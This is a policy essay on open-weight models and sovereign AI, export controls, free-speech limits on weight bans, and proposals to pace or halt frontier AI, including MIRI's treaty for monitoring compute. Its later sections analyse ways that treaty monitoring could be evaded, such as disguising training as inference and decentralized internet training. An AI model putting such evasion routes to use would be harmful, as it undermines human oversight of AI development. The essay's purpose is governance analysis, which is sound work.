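Governments outside the United States and China can use open weights to get capable AI that no foreign power can switch off. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions. Fifty of the projects are building language models, and 40 of those disclose how. Seventeen started from scratch, 19 started from an existing open-weight model, and four did both, so 23 of the 40 rely at least partly on weights that someone else published.

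The June order strengthened their case because it cut off users in allied countries over a dispute they had no part in. A ministry that had downloaded an open model could have kept using the same version for years.

Open weights don't make a government fully independent, though. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, and the European think tank CFG warns that adopting them uncritically swaps one dependency for another. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) likens China's approach, giving away the weights in order to sell the products and services around them, to Huawei's in telecoms. A government that runs K3 still needs chips, probably from Nvidia or Huawei, and it needs Moonshot to keep releasing weights if it wants a better model next year.

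That last dependency became more worrying in October 2026, when Beijing proposed export controls on AI. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, treats the proposal as a possible shift away from China's long-standing support for open models and considers what it means for sovereignty. Restricting new releases would not affect existing copies, but models improve so quickly that a copy with no successor might be far behind within a year or two.

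### Beijing's control over the next release

China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for openness and sharing in AI in a speech on 17 July, a few days before the American debate. He also called for security and controllability, and for better measures against losing control of AI. Webster cautions against reading the call for openness as a promise, and concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control but has not decided how to balance them.

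The Chinese government could have stopped Moonshot from publishing K3, so it presumably found the risk acceptable. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change its mind, because China already monitors its internet closely and running the best models takes a lot of hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to do so. Open releases have brought Chinese developers attention, talent and goodwill. He adds that a company short of chips struggles to serve many users while training its next model. American chip controls may therefore have encouraged Chinese companies to publish their weights and let others supply the computers.

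On 16 October, two Chinese ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned or restricted exports. It would restrict exports of large models that were trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, have at least 2 trillion parameters, or rank in the global top ten. It would also ban exports of models trained on what China calls its "core data", according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026). Foreigners could still use restricted models through apps and websites.

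China's draft export controls are lighter for open releases. The Commerce Ministry promised simplified licensing for them and exempted technology already in the public domain, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, describes the licensing as automatic. Rong (2026) explains in the Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* that the draft would not restrict the already published versions of K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, although both models exceed 2 trillion parameters. Beijing had little choice about those versions, since it cannot recall them.

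China could still restrict future models. Companies had to start registering certain transfers the day the draft came out, and within a week an account linked to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and could release models openly. If a company registers every release, officials have a record and a chance to object, even if they approve everything at first. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the draft as a signal that Beijing can stop open releases, though it isn't doing so now. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes the ministry's assurance that the revision is routine and targets no country, but also quotes a Chinese analyst who calls the AI listings a new way to prevent proliferation.

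The signals had been mixed since July, when Reuters reported that Chinese officials were talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. If Beijing restricts future releases, it will slow the spread of open models more than Washington can alone, and it will gain leverage over every country that builds on them.

### Where American export controls still reach

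In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

Before a company publishes a model's weights, it alone holds them, and a government can require a licence to send them abroad. Publication is harder to control because American export regulations generally exclude technology and software that anyone can obtain freely. The repealed AI Diffusion Rule covered only weights that developers kept private. To control publication, the Bureau of Industry and Security would have to change the exclusion for freely available technology, and it would still have no authority over a company publishing in Beijing.

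Washington can influence such a company earlier, by restricting what it needs to build a model. Chip licences and the November rule limit the compute available for training, and action against distillation limits what a developer can learn from American models. These measures may delay the next model like K3, but they came too late for K3 itself, which Moonshot trained despite four years of chip controls.

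The Entity List is poorly suited to controlling open-weight models, because it restricts what American companies supply to a listed foreign company, and someone who downloads a free model supplies nothing. A listing might still deter American businesses from using the model, since few would want to argue in court that downloading it is allowed, but Amodei's objection applies to those businesses too. An article in Just Security concludes that export controls may gain time but are unlikely to succeed once open releases and developer networks have spread innovation around the world.

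### Free speech and an American ban

A ban on publishing weights would also face constitutional objections. Thorlin (2026) finds in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Nobody even knows whether weights are speech, as Vagle (2026) notes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*.

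The closest precedents concern computer code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a challenge to export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The case for protecting weights is weaker, since no one reads them to learn what their author thinks, although researchers study and discuss them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

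If courts treated weights like that program, the government would have to show that a restriction served an important interest and did not burden much more speech than necessary. A ban on all open-weight models would probably fail, because most of them are harmless. Courts would be more likely to uphold a rule limited to models that had shown a dangerous ability in testing.

A licence requirement raises a further problem, because courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that film censors must decide promptly and bear the burden of proof, and that a court must review their decisions quickly. Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. These protections would make licensing somewhat slower and less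 secret, but courts would be less likely to strike down the whole system.

The Supreme Court's ruling in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) may not support a ban limited to Chinese models. The Court upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States, but it relied on the data that the app could send to China. A model running on an American company's own servers need not send anything to its developer. Sanctions could also be challenged, because the emergency-powers law behind most of them does not let the president block trade in "informational materials". Federal courts cited that exception in 2020 when they stopped President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok.

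Even a lawful order against publication may come too late. In March 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. That September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped its case.

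## Proposals to slow AI development or put it in one project

Nobody can recall a model after its weights are public, so some people want governments to act earlier, while companies are still building it. They propose to slow the leading developers, stop them, or merge them into one project. All these plans require someone to monitor every developer that matters, which is feasible only if there are few such developers.

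### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one ever becomes necessary, but they did not ask for a slowdown now. The statement had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day (Nolan, 2026). A later count of 1,324 includes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026).

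Their main worry was AI that builds better AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code. It also reports that Anthropic had become the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. OpenAI supported the letter, saying in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that it expected AI to speed up its own development so much that the world might one day need to set the pace of that development.

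The prisoner's dilemma in Axios' headline explains why the employees turned to the government. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but each gains by carrying on, whatever the others do, so a promise to slow down means little unless the others can check it. An agreement is more likely to hold if it involves only a few companies. If each of five companies has an independent 95% chance of keeping its promise, all five will keep it 77% of the time (0.95<sup>5</sup>). With a hundred companies, the chance is under 1%. Competitors who agree to hold back a product may also break antitrust law, which is another reason to involve the state.

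The letter does not bind the signatories or their employers. It also leaves open who would decide when to slow development. A government with the power to slow all developers could probably use that power to slow only one of them.

### Amodei's speed limit

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators with the same access as employees, joint control of the pace of AI by industry and democratic governments, and safety talks with China while chip controls stay in place. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably.

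The White House chose a lighter approach, a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

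*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law with five elements: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. He also suggested letting the government block training or releases, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits on frontier AI* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), a summary of an Axios report.

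The wait would not stop research, because staff could go on working with the previous model. Suppose the next model would take 300 days to build with the old model's help, and the new model makes the work *s* times as fast. A wait of *w* days then adds

extra time = *w* × (1 − 1/*s*)

If the new model doubles the pace of research, a 90-day wait adds 45 days, and the work takes 195 days instead of 150. If the new model makes research ten times as fast, the wait adds 81 days, and the work takes 111 days instead of 30. The rule delays research only a little while AI is a modest help and a lot once AI does most of the research. A series of models in which each helps build the next could advance at most about four times a year. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the rule to itself, according to Parekh, which would allow 26 advances a year.

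If a law applied the wait only to much stronger models, a company could avoid it by improving its models in small steps, unless regulators compared each model with the last one that completed the wait. Foreign competitors are a harder problem, because the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months, and two waits of 90 days would use up most of that lead. This is why Amodei wants to keep the chip controls while negotiating with Beijing.

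*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's ideas were poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, who advises Trump, called the plan regulatory capture. Karpf had already asked in September why anyone should let the industry police itself, and pointed out that Amodei was calling for a slowdown while running the company that is winning the race and is about to sell shares.

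The objection is stronger for some parts of the plan than for others. Compulsory audits cost a newcomer proportionately more than they cost Anthropic, and a power to block training could shut newcomers out altogether. The wait itself most hurts whoever has the strongest model and gives everyone else time to catch up. Still, a leader that is already profitable might welcome slower, less expensive competition. Sacks's criticism also doesn't address the employees' worry, since a rule that suits Anthropic can still be needed.

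On the same day as Amodei, OpenAI's leaders said that developers should prove their safety measures work before they build smarter systems. Any such law would go to a Congress that Democrats control from January 2027, and would probably still need Trump's signature.

### A treaty to halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about advanced AI for two decades, thinks a speed limit is far too little. Its researchers expect anyone who builds superintelligence with present methods to lose control of it, and think that this could kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing models.

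The draft bans any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a tenth of the European Union's threshold and a hundredth of California's. DeepSeek's V3 took about three times that much. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP need approval, and smaller ones are free. Models that already exist may get up to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of further training. To enforce these limits, the parties would bring nearly all AI chips under supervision:

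1. **Report.** Owners declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments check the declarations against sales records, electricity use, satellite images and tips from whistleblowers.
2. **Gather.** Large data centres stay where they are and keep their owners. Smaller clusters move into supervised buildings, and their owners use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now.
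3. **Count.** Each country gives a new international body a register of its chips, with serial numbers where it has them, and updates it every 90 days. Moving chips takes 14 days' notice. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction.
4. **Follow new chips.** Inspectors track production from the factory to the data centre, including the high-bandwidth memory. A factory that they cannot monitor has to stop making AI chips.
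5. **Watch the work.** Inspectors and cameras stay on site. They measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun some declared jobs to see whether the results match. They can also require slow connections between chips, which still allow inference but make large-scale training impractical. If they cannot tell what the chips are doing, the owner has to turn them off.
6. **Approve training.** A run between the two thresholds needs written consent from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, and may use only approved techniques.

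Scher and colleagues calculated how fast clusters of different sizes could reach the two thresholds, assuming they ran 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed. They also estimated when governments would have registered the clusters of each size.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
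| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

The largest clusters are the most dangerous and the easiest to find, so most of the world's chips would be under supervision within days. Small clusters are harder to find. The draft's text gives countries 120 days to gather every cluster above 16 H100s, but under its timetable the smallest would take until the second year. Scher and colleagues think finding clusters of 10,000 chips is probably easy, are unsure about 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. They estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, where sales records would be little help in finding them.

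### What a violation would look like

A company that declared 2,000 H100s for running a chatbot but secretly used them for training would pass the lower threshold in under an hour and a half and the upper one in about six days. Another country that became suspicious could demand an explanation, and the accused government would have five days to give one. The treaty's Executive Council could then order an inspection, and the inspectors would have to be let in within 24 hours. This process takes about as long as reaching the upper threshold, so the permanent monitoring would have to catch most cheating by itself.

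A country could break the treaty's compute limit well before it built superintelligence. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could exceed the limit within hours, but it would need about two months to match the largest training run with a public estimate, which Epoch AI puts at 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Other countries would have some of that time to respond. They could impose sanctions, demand that the offender give up its chips or, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the data centre. Leaving the treaty would not help a country escape, because it would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters.

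The weakest part of the enforcement is the Executive Council. It would begin with two members, the United States and China. Both would have to agree to order an inspection, so either could block one on its own territory. Scher and colleagues rely on each power to spy on the other and act on what it learns, which both would do anyway. In the most important case, then, enforcement would depend more on the threat of force between two nuclear powers than on the inspectors.

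The draft would also let those two governments amend the treaty without any other member's consent, cap the world's production of AI chips and decide which research is too dangerous to allow. Scher and colleagues accept that someone could abuse the chip monitoring and the tracking of researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in command of it. A halt would give the world time to prepare better institutions. This comparison is fair if superintelligence is close, but if it is far away or impossible, the world would have accepted the surveillance and given up the benefits of better AI for nothing.

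Their case for acting early is also relevant to Amodei's plan. They think it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than to check that an existing model is not doing dangerous research, because harmless and dangerous research both consist of inference. A speed limit on self-improvement requires checking what existing models are doing, which would need evaluators inside the company who could see which model was working on what. It would be hard to place those evaluators in a Chinese laboratory.

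### One project instead of several

Another way to stop developers from racing each other is to allow only one. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed an international institution with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban such work everywhere else, protect the project with very high security and share the benefits. Companies could still build narrow AI for particular tasks. Hausenloy and his co-authors set aside whether governments would agree to this.

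The research group Forethought examined a smaller version of the single-project proposal in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. Forethought compared a single American-led project with several competing ones and tentatively concluded against merging them.

A single project would mean that Western companies no longer had to race one another. Forethought thinks this benefit is smaller than it looks, because regulation could also slow the companies down, teams inside the project might still compete, and rivalry has benefits too, such as companies examining each other's systems and publishing safety research to look responsible.

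The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A merged project could combine its members' chips. At the end of 2025, the five leading developers together were using about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, three and a half times as many as OpenAI alone. Training compute has recently grown about fivefold a year, a rate at which an increase of that size takes roughly nine months. A longer lead would let the United States go more slowly at the most dangerous point. But bureaucracy could cancel out the gain, and China might respond by merging its own laboratories, stealing more technology or blockading Taiwan. A government that had created the project to beat China might also find it politically hard to pause.

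A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to secure them with. It would also be a more valuable target, so spies would try harder and start sooner. A very large project could even have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller ones combined. As a rough calculation, if five projects each have an independent 10% chance of having their model weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft is 41%, so a single project would be safer even if the extra attention tripled its risk to 30%. But the same spies would attack all five, so the risks are not really independent. The government could also require better security from separate companies without merging them.

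Forethought's strongest argument is that a single project would make it easier for a few insiders to gain power by keeping the best AI for themselves or building secret loyalties into it. The project would have no rivals with the expertise to expose wrongdoing and no commercial need to sell its best systems to outsiders. It would also work more closely with the president than five companies could. A charter could limit the project's powers and let many companies sell its models, but a project that became powerful enough could ignore it. Forethought notes that such rules would be a matter of policy, whereas a company with competitors has to sell good products to survive.

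Forethought concedes that the harm of merging depends on how concentrated power would be anyway, and the best reply starts there. The events of 2026 suggest it would be quite concentrated. The US government took two models offline with a single letter, and its rules for reviewing new ones are secret. A public project created by law could have published rules, independent inspectors and oversight by both parties in Congress, none of which OpenAI had when it agreed to delay GPT-5.6. The leaders of a single project could also stop without persuading four competitors. If the project were international and several governments could each veto dangerous steps, one country's leader could not take it over alone.

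This is a good argument against leaving things as they are, but it is weaker against Forethought's alternative of several projects under proper regulation. Congress could give those companies published rules and independent inspectors too, and they could still expose one another. An international project would address the worry about a single president. But it would have to include China to end the race, and would then need much of the verification in MIRI's treaty to show that no member had kept a second project at home.

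### The Baruch Plan

Governments discussed such an arrangement for nuclear technology in 1946. That March, a committee advising the US State Department proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, beginning with the uranium mines. It doubted that inspection alone could work, because much of the same equipment serves both power stations and bombs. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs after the controls were in place, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation.

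The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with the Americans destroying their weapons before any inspections began. It also refused to give up its veto. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

MIRI's draft avoids both Soviet objections to the Baruch Plan, since the two powers would stop at the same time and each would keep its veto. However, this leaves the draft's Executive Council weak. The Baruch Plan had stronger enforcement on paper, and the Soviet Union, whose agreement it most needed, would not accept it for that reason.

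Uranium and chips also differ in ways that matter for control:

- **Supply.** Many countries have uranium in the ground. Advanced chips need ASML's machines and a handful of factories, so it should be easier to follow them from the start.
- **Purpose.** Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapons typically use about 90%, so a sample tells an inspector a good deal. The same chip can serve a chatbot or train a forbidden model.
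- **Quantity.** Physics sets a rough minimum for the material in a bomb. The compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling.
- **Copies.** A stolen bomb is one bomb. Whoever steals a model's weights can copy them as often as they like.
- **Owners.** In 1946 the US government controlled the American nuclear programme. Private companies own most AI chips.

Only the first of these makes chips easier to control than uranium.

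### Whether large training runs will stay visible

Every plan to slow or halt AI assumes that outsiders can find the training runs that matter. They still can at the largest sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a public database last updated in November 2026, tracks these sites using satellite images and building permits. The biggest use as much power as a small city, and some go from empty land to operation in under two years. A government can also use tax records and spies.

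Companies have begun to split training between sites, mainly because a single place can rarely supply enough electricity. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), developers have already trained several frontier models on the combined chips of multiple data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* concludes that this could work for a 10-gigawatt training run. Each of ten linked one-gigawatt sites would be as easy to see as any other data centre of that size, so an inspector would mainly need to count them as one. The November rule on rented chips already counts linked sites this way.

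Training over the ordinary internet, with chips that belong to many unrelated people, challenges the premise more because there is no single owner who can be ordered to stop. The obstacle is the time needed to exchange data. Over a home connection, the exchange needed to train a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Researchers reduce this time by letting each participant train a copy of the model separately for a while, then combining only the most important changes in compressed form, but results get somewhat worse as more participants join.

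In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe what they call the largest such run. Anyone with the right hardware could take part, and a validator program checked whether each contribution improved the model. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. It answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. LLaMA-2-70B is an ordinary data-centre model from 2023, trained on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B did slightly worse on some other tests.

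Training took about 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP by the usual formula (6 × 7.2 × 10<sup>10</sup> × 1.1 × 10<sup>12</sup>). That is a thousandth of the largest run with a public estimate. Epoch AI found that in December 2025 the biggest active network had about 0.3% of the computing power of a frontier data centre. The compute in internet runs had been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both rates continued, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen this decade, because volunteers and small companies would have trouble gathering enough chips. It estimates that today's networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000.

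How much this matters depends on the compute threshold a law sets. Internet training is about 200 times below the 10<sup>26</sup> operations in California's and New York's laws, so it will probably not let any frontier model escape those laws in the next year or two. But the Covenant run already reached half of MIRI's limit. MIRI's treaty would have caught that run because each participant was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, equal to about 18 H100s, which is above the treaty's 16-H100 threshold for registering a cluster. However, *Agora* (2026) presents a system for training on thousands of consumer devices, each holding only part of the model, so that no participant ever has the complete weights. If systems like this work at scale, registering clusters of 16 H100s will not be enough.

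Falling compute needs weaken the premise more. According to Scher and colleagues, Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today, the most the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would allow, will take under 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, and nobody would have to report it. A single invention can also produce about two years' worth of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven.

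If training runs over the internet keep growing twentyfold a year and each unit of compute keeps achieving three times as much, the effective scale of these runs will grow sixtyfold a year. At that rate, they would take about 20 months to close a thousandfold gap with a frontier that stood still. Both trends could slow well before then, and the estimate ignores the quality lost in spread-out training. But a treaty that limited only large training runs would hold the frontier still, so others might catch up with the leading companies in less than two years.

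Scher and colleagues know this, so their draft would also restrict research on more efficient training, on better AI chips and on training outside supervised buildings, which would presumably cover projects like Covenant and Agora. Inspectors would have to interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in suspect organisations, because counting chips would not reveal this research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of, but that millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI. As a halt went on, enforcing it would depend increasingly on monitoring people instead of machines.
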